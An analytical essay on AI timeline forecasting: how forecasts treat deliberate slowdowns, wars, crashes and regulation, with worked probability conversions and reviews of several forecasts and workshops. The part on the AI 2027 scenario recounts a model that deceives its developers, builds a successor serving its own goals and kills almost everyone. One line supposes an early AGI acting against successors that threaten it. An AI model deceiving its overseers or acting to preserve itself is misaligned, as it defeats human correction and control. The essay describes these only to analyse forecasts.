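A reader cannot check for double counting unless the forecaster says whether the date allows for a deliberate slowdown. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear about this. Its supplementary documents implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but its members had not thought much about the question, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. They decided to make future forecasts "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible" and edited the documents to match.

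*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which contains this clarification, also charts how the group's AGI forecasts have changed since 2021. The older forecasts were made without an agreed assumption about slowdowns, so the change of definition could explain part of any difference between them and the newer ones. That part is probably small, because people who had hardly thought about slowdowns are unlikely to have added much time for them.

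The *AI 2027* supplement is similarly ambiguous. A chart caption says that the forecast assumes no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no significant supply chain disruption. The text says that the final forecast takes geopolitics and macroeconomics into account. Both could be true if the forecasters considered, say, an ordinary recession or a government that speeds up AI for military reasons. But readers cannot tell whether the 2030 median allows for an investment crash, or whether a new export control would count as a supply chain disruption.

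Cotra was clearer in 2020. She said that her report did not model outside events that could halt the normal progress of AI research.

| Forecast | Stated condition | Government pause | Investment crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | No outside event halts normal research | Excluded | Excluded |
| Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025 | No catastrophe, slowdown or major supply disruption | Excluded | Unclear |
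| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Development as fast as technically feasible | Excluded | Unclear |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Excluded if substantial | Included, if taken literally |

The AI Futures Project's two conditions from 2026 are worded similarly but exclude different things. The August wording could exclude a crash, because a crash would make development slower than is technically feasible. However, "technically feasible" cannot mean progress with unlimited money, because the group's model uses a projection of how much compute companies will be able to buy. The November wording does not exclude a crash, because a crash is not deliberate. The November forecast should therefore be slightly later than one that also ruled out a crash, unless the forecasters didn't have crashes in mind.

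### Reasons to assume no slowdown

A forecast that assumes no slowdown shows officials what will happen if they do nothing. Suppose that a dangerous AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody intervenes, but a forecaster expects governments to act and publishes 40%. An official who reads the 40% may decide that there is no hurry. If other officials decide the same, governments will not act and the chance will be 80%.

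The AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown because it considers that conditional forecast more informative than an attempt to weigh different levels of slowdown. Its members study AI progress and have no special ability to predict what Congress or the Chinese government will do. Readers who know more about politics can combine the technical forecast with their own estimate of a slowdown.

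Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project both assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so their disagreement is about the technology. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 "if we do nothing to slow down". He adds that collective action would lengthen these timelines.

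Forecasters can also use conditions to estimate what a piece of evidence would imply. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute in which 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters considered hypothetical test results. One question asked how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. This condition is more precise than "no substantial slowdown" because people can test whether AI has met it.

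### Objections to the condition

Many readers mistake a conditional forecast for a prediction of what will happen. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the AI Futures Project had delayed its "doom timeline" and now predicted superintelligence in 2034. The article doesn't mention a condition, but that was not the newspaper's fault, because the project had not yet settled on one.

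By November the group had attached a condition to its forecast, but did not always repeat it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo saying that it seems the intelligence explosion (a period of rapid self-improvement by AI) "will be happening in 2027 after all". Neither the quotation nor the title of the group's own post includes the condition, though the post itself gives it in parentheses.

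Specialists also simplify the forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, summarizes the group's view in his main text as "they predict superintelligence in 2027". This omits the condition of no deliberate slowdown and turns a 35–65% chance of TED-AI into a flat prediction. This does little harm to his argument, which is technical. He thinks METR's report is evidence about the automation of AI research but not about the later step to superintelligence, which a lack of data from other fields might delay. The summary is more likely to mislead a legislator, because the missing condition concerns what legislators do.

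Forecasters could avoid most confusion about the assumption of no deliberate slowdown by stating it in the headline and publishing an unconditional estimate alongside the conditional one. The unconditional estimate would be less reliable, but readers who see only the conditional one will probably treat it as unconditional anyway.

A conditional forecast also cannot be scored if a slowdown occurs. The word "substantial" in the November forecast makes this worse, because a forecaster whose date has passed could blame almost any delay. A forecaster can reduce the problem by saying in advance what would count as a substantial slowdown, such as a legal limit on training compute that lasts more than three months.

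Redwood Research's attempt to make Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI precise accounts for some policy shocks but not others. One criterion is that AI could automate much of remote white-collar work if companies adopted it and regulation allowed it. Redwood Research would consider the prediction clearly false if AI was obviously incapable of meeting any of the criteria by the start of July 2027. A law that stops companies from using AI for such work would not affect this test, but a ban on training would, because the AI would never exist.

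People can also score a forecast's predictions about the steps toward a milestone before any slowdown begins. The AI Futures Project compared the actual pace of progress with the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, and also found that a predicted mid-2026 consolidation of China's AI projects had apparently not happened. Such checks can discredit a model well before the date of its main forecast.

The most serious objection to assuming no deliberate slowdown is that a slowdown may affect the arrival date more than anything the forecast includes. Governments tightly restrict nuclear power and human cloning, and they could restrict advanced chips because few factories make them. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, it would hardly matter whether the technical forecast was 2028 or 2030. All the conditional forecasts would look far too early, even if they were correct about the technology.

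Technical uncertainty may be just as large as uncertainty about policy. Lifland's December 2025 forecast had more than 50 years between its median and its 90% date, and his main reasons for lengthening the model's timeline were mistakes in the model and a shortage of data, not regulation. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. If they are right, progress could slow without government action. Noah Smith, who writes the blog, also doubts that deliberately slowing AI is the right thing to debate. But none of this shows that regulation will have a small effect, so readers still need to know what a forecaster assumes about it.

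### Forecasts that invite a slowdown

The November post predicts an SAR in 2027 but also calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. That same month, according to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security had improved greatly. If people believe such forecasts and act on them, the predicted events will not happen on schedule.

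This is awkward for anyone who wants to publish an unconditional forecast, because the number has to account for its own effect. Suppose that a milestone has an 80% chance of arriving by some date without a slowdown, that a slowdown would always prevent this, and that the chance of a slowdown is half of whatever probability the forecaster publishes. If the forecaster publishes 80%, the chance of a slowdown is 40% and the true probability falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. If the forecaster publishes 48% instead, the slowdown becomes less likely and the true probability rises to about 61%. The only figure that remains correct after publication is the solution of

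p = 0.8 × (1 − 0.5p),

which is about 57%. Real forecasters don't know how much influence they have, and a single blog post usually has little. The conditional forecast avoids the calculation, since it remains 80% however many readers decide to support a pause.

But readers can also respond by speeding up AI development. A government that believes a rival will have an SAR next year may pay for more data centres, and investors may do the same. Assuming that nobody slows development does not rule this out, so even a conditional forecast can affect the outcome it predicts.

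Sceptics might also notice that people who want a pause have a motive to publish early dates, and that nobody could disprove those dates if a pause succeeded. This is a reason to examine the evidence for the dates closely, but Anthropic's redactions to METR's report make that difficult in this case.

### Converting a conditional forecast

A reader who has a conditional forecast and an opinion about slowdowns can calculate an unconditional one. Let G(t) be the probability that the milestone arrives by date t without a slowdown, and let q be the probability of a slowdown that delays the milestone by a fixed time. Then

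F(t) = (1 − q)G(t) + qG(t − delay).

The first term covers futures without a slowdown, and the second covers futures with one, where the probability by date t is what it would have been by an earlier date without the slowdown.

Halstead's figures are G = 60% for January 2030 and 80% for January 2035. Take a 30% chance of a five-year delay as an illustration:

F(January 2030) = 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0 = 42%

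F(January 2035) = 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 74%

The zero in the first line is G for January 2025, because no AC existed then. The second line uses 60% for the futures with a slowdown, because a five-year delay gives them the probability that originally applied to January 2030. The slowdown lowers the 2030 probability by 18 percentage points but the 2035 probability by only 6. It also moves the median from before January 2030 to after it.

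The conversion works only if G excludes slowdowns. Halstead's August figures exclude them, but the group's older forecasts may already account for some, so applying the formula to those forecasts could subtract for the same slowdowns twice.

### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI progresses quickly or slowly, although fast progress could alarm governments and slow progress could give them more time to act. The table shows how Halstead's figures change if the overall chance of a five-year delay stays at 30% but depends on whether the AC would otherwise have arrived by January 2030.

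| Slowdown is likelier when progress is | Chance of a slowdown if the AC would arrive by January 2030 | Chance otherwise | AC by January 2030 | AC by January 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 30% | 42% | 74% |
| Fast | 45% | 7.5% | 33% | 78.5% |
| Slow | 10% | 60% | 54% | 68% |

If fast progress provokes the slowdown, early dates become less likely and arrival by 2035 becomes more likely, because the slowdown then occurs mostly in futures where the AC can arrive by 2035 even after a five-year delay. All three rows of the table use a 30% chance of a slowdown, but the probability for 2030 ranges from 33% to 54%. Converting a near-term forecast therefore requires a view on what would trigger a slowdown as well as how likely one is.

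A slowdown may also come too late. The formula treats the delay as if it began on the day of the forecast, but a pause that starts in January 2028 cannot delay an AC that a company built in 2027. Suppose that the chance of an AC by January 2028 is 30%, and that with 30% probability governments then stop all progress for five years. In the futures with a pause, the probability stays at 30% until January 2033. For January 2030 the unconditional figure is

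0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 51%,

compared with 42% from the simple formula. The figure for January 2035 remains 74%. If a company kept its AC secret, governments might impose the pause after the milestone had already passed. Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, and few governments could negotiate and enforce an international pause that quickly.

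Finally, many slowdowns would reduce the pace of progress without stopping it. If a policy halves the pace from today, a milestone that was two years away arrives two years late, and one that was ten years away arrives ten years late, so a single fixed delay cannot represent both. The forecaster should instead replace G(t − delay) with the value of G halfway between today and t. For example, if the forecast is made in January 2027 using Halstead's probabilities, the probability for January 2033 given a slowdown would be the 60% that he gave for January 2030.

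## Giving shocks probabilities and writing them into scenarios

Converting a conditional forecast into an unconditional one requires a probability for each shock and an estimate of the delay it would cause. Most timeline forecasts include neither. Some forecasters have assigned probabilities to shocks, either as factors in one long calculation or as answers to questions about particular policies. Others include a shock in a scenario without estimating its probability.

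### Five shocks in one calculation

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) separately estimates the probability that each of several shocks will delay AI. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The paper's milestone is demanding because AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and companies must already have deployed it at scale.

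The paper lists ten conditions that must all hold, estimates the probability of each one given those before it, and multiplies these probabilities. A second column gives the corresponding estimates for 2100.

| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than people do | 40% | Not an obstacle |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
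| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| A depression does not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| All of them | 0.4% | 41% |

For 2043, the chance of avoiding all five shocks is

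0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.38.

The five technical and industrial conditions have a combined probability of about 1.06%, and multiplying that by the 38% chance of avoiding every shock gives 0.4%. The shocks therefore cut the forecast by a factor of less than three, while the other conditions cut it by a factor of more than ninety. Removing every shock would raise the forecast only to about 1%, so anyone who finds 0.4% absurdly low has to dispute mainly the probabilities in the first five rows.

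Because each shock has its own row, readers can remove any they want to exclude, which they can't do with a Metaculus median. For example, dividing the paper's overall forecast by the 70% for regulation gives 0.57%, its forecast if no government or company chooses to hold AI back.

### Where the five figures come from

The regulation figure is a guess. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected pressure for regulation to rise sharply once people saw that computers could think and talk and were getting cheaper every year. They pointed to technologies that societies have restricted, such as human cloning and, in the United States from 2013 to 2017, genetic tests sold directly to consumers. They still thought the economic benefits would probably outweigh that pressure. The 10% chance of a delay caused by AI covers futures in which an early, expensive AGI warns people to slow down, or acts to stop successors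 that would threaten it.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worked out the war figure in the most detail. Six superforecasters had given a 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. If that risk stays constant, the chance over fifteen years is 1 − 0.86³, or about 36%. Polls of international relations experts, extrapolated similarly, implied as much as 71%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards lower numbers but raised them because a country that saw a rival nearing AGI might attack while it still could. They settled on a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would push the milestone past the deadline. Multiplying the two gives the 30% chance of derailment.

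Taiwan dominates this estimate because it had 92% of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing in 2019. The chairman of TSMC, which runs the main factories, had said they could not operate after an invasion because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad. Even a bloodless takeover followed by sanctions would cut off most of the supply.

The paper assigns a 5% chance to derailment by a natural pandemic and 5% to derailment by an engineered one. It counts the Great Depression as the only depression in about 200 years of American history that clearly slowed technology. US patent applications fell by more than 40% and did not return to their earlier peak until the 1960s. One event in 200 years suggests a chance of about 10% over twenty years, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that half of such depressions would delay AGI past 2043.

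The table has no separate row for a crash confined to AI. Investors could abandon AI companies while the rest of the economy kept growing, as they abandoned many internet companies in 2000, and a base rate for depressions does not cover that. The paper does mention investment lost to, for example, a war scare or a depression, and it lists cautious investors among the reasons chip and power production might grow too slowly.

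### Objections to the multiplication

A war or a depression may delay AGI without preventing it. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a commenter whom Sanders addresses as Paul asked whether a war over Taiwan was supposed to make AGI impossible. He thought it would only make AGI harder, and so should be counted with the other considerations that lengthen or shorten a timeline, not as a separate hurdle. Sanders replied that the figures are the odds that no war, pandemic or depression delays AGI beyond 2043, not the odds that none occurs. He expected that most such events would not cause that much delay.

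This answers the objection arithmetically, but the figures then depend on a forecast of late arrival. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if transformative AGI came by 2043, it would probably come in the last five years, when even a short delay would miss the deadline. They advise anyone who expects it within five or ten years to lower the derailment probabilities substantially. A 40% chance of severe war over twenty years, spread evenly, is only about 12% over five. A milestone that would otherwise arrive in 2028 could also slip by ten years and still meet a 2043 deadline. A forecaster with a median of 2028 therefore can't use the 38% figure. The column for 2100 shows the same dependence on timing, since the chance of avoiding derailment rises to 72% when there are decades to recover.

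Several commenters accused the paper of the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a forecaster can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each one a moderate probability. The paper discusses an example from 2015, when the election forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 2% by treating it as six stages with a 50% chance each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably a strong one, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%.

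Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did adjust each figure for the ones before it. For example, they assume that a world on its way to AGI builds chip factories much faster than today's world and faces a higher risk of war. They also cite the 41% figure for 2100 to show that their method can produce high numbers.

That shows the method isn't rigged, but individual figures can still be wrong. If the world had expanded chip production as much as the fifth condition requires, much of the new capacity would probably be outside Taiwan, and an invasion would do less damage. Sanders called this "a great criticism" and accepted that the estimated risk from Taiwan might be too high. Similarly, regulation strict enough to stop AGI would probably have slowed algorithms and chips as well, so it should be rarer in futures that have met the first five conditions.

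Sanders clarified that the first five rows give the chance of AGI if nothing derails it, and the last five give the chance that nothing does, given a world otherwise on track. The two halves can then be multiplied, but a forecaster must keep every effect of war and regulation out of the first half. This is hard for anyone who judges how fast industries grow from a history full of wars and regulation.

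The shocks are also correlated. A war over Taiwan could cause a depression, and the 200-year base rate does not separate depressions that follow wars from those that don't. If every depression that delayed AGI came with a war that also delayed it, the chance of avoiding both would be 70%, compared with 66.5% when the two probabilities are multiplied. If all five shocks overlapped as much as possible, the chance of avoiding them all would be 70% instead of 38%, and the forecast for 2043 would be 0.74%, still below 1%.

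Correlation among the technical conditions affects the forecast much more. Better algorithms, cheaper computation and larger factories tend to arrive together because each attracts money for the others. The paper suggests that readers who consider a group of conditions inseparable keep the probability of the least likely one and set the rest to 100%. Treating all five technical conditions this way leaves the 16% for running costs as the only technical probability below 100%, and the forecast rises to 6%.

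The list of shocks is also one-sided, since it includes only events that slow AI down. One commenter guessed that an invasion of Taiwan had a 20% chance of making transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, presumably by starting an arms race. Another added three upward shocks: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an early AGI, and an investment boom. If each has a 5% chance of putting a delayed world back on schedule, the forecast rises to about 14%, and at 1% each it is about 3%. The same commenter admitted that catching up would be difficult if, as the paper's technical figures imply, most worlds would miss the deadline by decades. Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had not assigned these events any probability, and that assigning one was very reasonable.

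### Questions about particular policies

A panel can instead consider one policy at a time. In May 2023, Metaculus published the results of a two-day workshop it had held with the Future of Life Institute, which had organised that spring's open letter calling for a six-month pause. About 20 professional forecasters and subject experts took part, and five or six of them answered a typical question. They were asked how likely a policy was if some event came first, and how likely a dangerous development was with and without a policy. These were some of the median answers:

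| Question | If the condition holds | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Will the US limit training computation by 2025? (Condition: a moderate AI catastrophe comes first) | 30% | 10% |
| Will AI agents improve themselves repeatedly? (Condition: rules stop language models from calling themselves through their own interface) | 67% | 90% |
| Same question (Condition: those rules and a ban on releasing powerful models openly) | 60% | 90% |

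To count as a "moderate catastrophe," an event only had to prompt a public statement of concern from a senior official in a permanent member state of the UN Security Council. Participants gave this an 80% chance by 2030. They repeatedly argued that such a warning could win support for policies that had seemed politically impossible.

Workshop participants also estimated how likely the policies were. They gave the interface rules a 7% chance by 2027 and limits on computing capacity 15%. They put the chance of a treaty letting the US and China monitor each other's large training runs at 16% by 2030. They considered a joint promise by three of the largest AI companies to hold back development or deployment before 2027 much more likely, at 50%.

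Combining the two kinds of answer shows how little an unlikely policy matters in an unconditional forecast. With a 7% chance of interface rules, the probability of repeated self-improvement is

0.07 × 0.67 + 0.93 × 0.90 ≈ 0.88,

only two percentage points below the figure without any rules. If the chance of the rules rose to 50%, the result would be about 79%. A forecaster can therefore leave out a policy with a large effect and lose little accuracy, as long as the policy stays improbable.

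*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a later three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI able to speed up algorithmic research tenfold. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model. A law that let the president halt a company's training run would not be enough.

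Beforehand, the organisers gave participants a list of 35 American innovations. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects on the list but only 23% of past AI developments. Participants made estimates, discussed them and then revised them privately, without having to agree. Hardly anyone changed their mind after the discussion. The average of their median estimates was 34%, with an average 90% interval from 11% to 61%. Experts averaged 40% and forecasters 28%.

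| Form of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of AI companies | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Company nationalised partway through | 4% |
| Company compelled by law | 3% |

The 34% is conditional on such an AI first appearing in the United States by 2035, which excludes futures in which government involvement delays it past that date. For example, if the government took over the leading project in 40% of futures, and the AI arrived by 2035 in 50% of those futures and 75% of the others, government projects would account for only 31% of the futures that meet the condition (0.20 / 0.65). The 34% is therefore not an estimate of how likely the government is to try to build such an AI, and it doesn't show whether a government project would be faster or slower than a private one.

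In the pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration, then estimated it again supposing particular test results. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was initially 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Supposing that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects raised the superforecasters' median to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. Success at day-long AI research tasks would have changed the forecasts little, since many participants already expected it by 2027.

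These answers show which evidence would change people's minds, which helps in deciding what to test, but they don't show what a policy would do. Shocks still affected the answers. One participant considered a high score on the day-long tasks very likely "barring some broader" disruption, so that person's estimate may have left out futures with a crash or a war, while someone else's may have included them.

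### Conditional probabilities and the effect of a policy

The workshop put the chance of self-improvement at 67% under interface rules and 90% without them, but the difference of 23 percentage points can't be attributed to the rules alone. Governments are more likely to act once danger is visible, so futures with a policy also differ from those without it in other ways.

This can be misleading. For example, suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and governments mostly impose a pause if it is fast.

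| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause | 50% | 5% |
| Milestone by 2030 without a pause | 90% | 20% |
| Milestone by 2030 with a pause | 60% | 10% |

The pause makes the milestone less likely in both columns. Now take all the futures with a pause. They make up 27.5% of the total, and progress is fast in 25 of those 27.5 points:

P(milestone | pause) = (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.025 × 0.10) / 0.275 ≈ 55%

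P(milestone | no pause) = (0.25 × 0.90 + 0.475 × 0.20) / 0.725 ≈ 44%

In this world, imposing a pause in every future would lower the probability of the milestone to 35%, and ruling one out in every future would raise it to 55%, so the pause reduces the probability by 20 points. But a panel that understood this world perfectly would report that the milestone is more likely with a pause than without one, and a legislator might wrongly conclude that pauses speed up AI.

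To predict what will happen, a forecaster should weight the 55% and the 44% by the chance of a pause, which gives 47%. Using the 35% and the 55% would give 49.5%, because this ignores that pauses come mostly when progress is fast. But an official deciding whether to impose a pause needs the 35% and the 55%.

The same problem may make the workshop's 23-point difference too small or too large. If governments restrict interfaces because self-improvement looks close, the 67% comes from unusually dangerous futures, and the difference understates how much the rules help. If only governments that are cautious about everything pass such rules, some of the 23 points are due to their other precautions. Similarly, a catastrophe may make limits on computation more likely, but it may also be a sign that AI has become more capable, which would encourage such limits even without a catastrophe.

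A better question holds the state of the world fixed. For example, a panel could forecast the milestone in two futures with identical AI systems and test results, one where a bill passes the Senate by one vote and one where it fails by one vote. Any danger already visible would be the same in both, so the difference between the forecasts would be much closer to the law's effect. The workshop's published questions did not hold these conditions fixed.

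### Forecasts that trigger regulation

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes using conditional forecasts to decide when regulators step in. Under many existing proposals, regulators would act only after tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, which may be too late. Abaluck would give AI forecasting systems read-only access to each leading company's code, training runs and research notes. The systems would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the company carried on as planned. A probability above a set threshold would trigger oversight, most naturally a pause. The pause would end once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

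Abaluck specifies each forecast as precisely as a contract on a betting market. In one example, OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, before June 2028 without stronger protection against biological misuse. The systems would forecast the chance of an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029. An incident counts only if access to GPT-7 was a substantial cause, which excludes attacks that would have happened anyway.

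The systems must assume that development continues as planned. If they instead forecast what would actually happen, they would account for the pause that their own warning might cause. This could lower the probability below the threshold and cancel the pause.

Abaluck acknowledges that the conditional probabilities in the proposal do not measure the effects of interventions. Regulators would ideally know how much each possible intervention would reduce the risk, but that depends heavily on the intervention's details. He thinks forecasts that assume continued development are better at showing that some action is needed than at showing which one.

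AI systems may also not forecast well enough yet. Abaluck finds that the best ones are about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than proven superforecasters. For now, he would use predictions from both. Before regulators relied on the systems, he would test them on more frequent events, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Good results on these tests would be encouraging, but no one can check a system's record on disasters that have never happened. Abaluck says that a risk of human extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action, but he otherwise leaves the threshold open.

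Such a rule would complicate timeline forecasts, because pauses would come mainly when AI was advancing quickly. A forecaster would have to predict when the systems' estimates would cross the threshold and how long they would stay above it.

### Government decisions in *AI 2027*

A scenario includes a shock as an event in its story. *AI 2027*, which used a timeline model to date its superhuman coder, follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 the Chinese government unites the country's AI researchers in a national effort and concentrates its chips at one site. In early 2027 Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's best models. The American government responds by tightening security at OpenBrain and becoming more involved in its work. The US government workshop's write-up summarises the scenario as predicting a close partnership by 2027 in which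 the government controls key training and deployment decisions.

The story splits in the autumn of 2027. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest model, which by then does most of the company's research, is deceiving them. A whistleblower tells the press, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model when DeepCent is only months behind.

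In the race ending, the committee keeps the model running after superficial fixes. The model designs a successor to serve its own goals, wins the government's trust and eventually kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts the model, brings in outside experts, confirms that the model has been lying and replaces it with systems whose reasoning people can read. The government moves other American companies' chips to OpenBrain to stay ahead of China. The two countries later make a deal, and people survive, but a small group holds enormous power.

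The name of the "slowdown" ending can mislead readers looking for dates, because OpenBrain still builds superintelligence in 2028, only months later than in the race ending. Nobody bans large training runs, and the company ends up with more chips than before. The two endings therefore differ mainly in whether people stay in control, and comparing them gives almost no information about how many years a real pause would add. Neither ending includes an investment crash.

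Having two endings also doesn't mean each has a 50% chance. The forecasters wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would plausibly happen next. They added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, but did not present it as a recommendation.

### What a scenario can show

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a course that its writers recommend, not one that they predict. Its events depend on governments and companies choosing to follow the plan, so its dates can't be read as estimates of when those events will happen. The writers could expect superintelligence much sooner, and think it unlikely that anyone will adopt their plan, without contradicting the scenario. To use such a scenario in a timeline forecast, a forecaster would have to estimate the chance that the plan is adopted and the chance that it works if adopted,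 since the scenario includes neither estimate.

Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents two possible versions of 2035 as starting points for criticism and stress-testing, not as predictions or recommendations. One centres on AI that remains a tool, and the other on "d/acc", the idea of speeding up defensive technologies in particular. Foresight Institute worked with Metaculus to publish separate forecasting questions about the main milestones.

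A story is useful for showing the order in which things have to happen. In "The Pause Perdures", one of the four scenarios from the 2023 workshop, there is still no AI much more capable than GPT-4 in 2030. In the participants' account, terrorists use a language model in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries with a mix of real and faked material. Officials resign, and the scandal builds support for an international treaty against training runs of more than about 10²⁸ operations. China resists at first but signs because its access to AI chips depends on taking part. Engineers develop chips that authorities can track and switch off remotely, and the US and its allies use their control of the supply chain to make these features compulsory.

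Writing the steps down shows what the pause depends on. In this story, only three American company groups and the US government can train models at the level of GPT-5 or above, and China is at least five years behind. With twenty capable developers, or a Chinese company close to the lead, the same treaty would be much harder to negotiate and enforce. The pause also depends on some way to check compliance between the signing of the treaty and the spread of the new chips. A forecaster who assigns a 10% chance to "an international pause" without writing out the steps may miss these requirements.

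A scenario can show that a sequence of events seems possible, but not how probable it is. Adding detail often makes a story more convincing, but it can only lower the probability. Participants in the US government workshop put the chance of a government-led project at 34%, and the chance of one that takes the form of a consortium of companies at 14%. They also thought that the military or intelligence agencies would control 46% of government-led projects. If that share applies to consortia, the chance of a consortium under their control is about 6%.

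The 2023 workshop dealt with this by using its scenarios to find questions. Experts named developments that would push the world towards each of the four futures, the organisers ranked them, and the teams forecast policies and events connected with the twenty or so most important. These forecasts can limit the probability of a scenario that nobody has estimated directly. For example, a treaty banning large training runs would presumably require the US and China to let each other monitor such runs, and participants gave a monitoring treaty a 16% chance by 2030. If that figure is right, a pause that begins with a US–Chinese treaty before 2030 has a less than 16% chance, however coherent the rest of the scenario is.

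## Simulating cuts in compute and investment

The five-year delay in the conversions above was invented for the example. To estimate the delay from a real shock, forecasters represent the shock as a change in a model input, such as the amount of computation a company can use, and run the model with and without that change. The modelled delay is the difference between the two arrival dates.

### Three shapes of shock

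The easiest starting point is the pace of progress, ignoring what causes it. Kokotajlo's uplift calculation put the Automated Coder (AC) 21 months away, so 21 months of progress at the normal pace remain. A temporary stop sets the pace to zero for a while, a temporary slowdown only reduces it for a while, and with a permanently lower growth rate it never returns to normal.

| Shock, starting today | Calculation | Time until the AC |
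|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 21 months |
| Six-month stop | 6 + 21 | 27 months |
| One year at half pace | 12 + (21 − 6) | 27 months |
| Half pace permanently | 21 / 0.5 | 42 months |

A temporary shock that slows progress to a fraction r of its normal pace for D months delays a milestone by (1 − r) × D months, provided the milestone doesn't arrive during the shock. This delay doesn't depend on how far away the milestone is, so someone who thinks the AC is ten years away should still expect a six-month stop to delay it by six months. A permanent slowdown, however, causes a longer delay when the milestone is further away.

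During a slowdown, forecasters can't tell from the data whether it is temporary or permanent. If the pace halves in 2028, they have to use the cause of the slowdown to judge whether the pace will recover.

### When only training stops

The table assumes that all the inputs to progress stop together. Suppose instead that a government forbids new training runs for six months but allows research, and that half of normal progress comes from more training computation and half from better algorithms. By the end of the pause, the company has developed algorithms worth three months of progress but has not yet trained a model with them. Once it does, it is three months behind instead of six. If new chips kept arriving during the pause, it can also train on a larger cluster and recover much of the rest.

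UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that in late 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next flagship. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that continued smaller-scale research would make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's modelling gave a median delay of only two to three days for dangerous capabilities, a later milestone. Lifland considered this estimate slightly too low. The two claims are compatible if Amodei meant the date of the next model.

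Catching up may also be harder than this suggests. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the company had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. A company that skips the smaller run has the chips and the algorithms for the larger one but lacks the experience. Nobody has a good estimate of how much that experience matters.

Stored-up inputs can also make progress faster after a pause than it would have been without one. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the US and China agree to pause software progress from about 2030, while the world's stock of chips keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates what would happen if the deal collapsed. Compute would have grown about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, one that would have taken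 a year without the pause would take about two weeks after a collapse in 2033, and less than a day after one in 2040. A three-year pause would then delay the end of the explosion by only about two years. The 2040 figure is doubtful, because it depends on the fivefold rule holding over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, and because some experiments take more than a day however many chips are available.

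### Time horizons under slower compute growth

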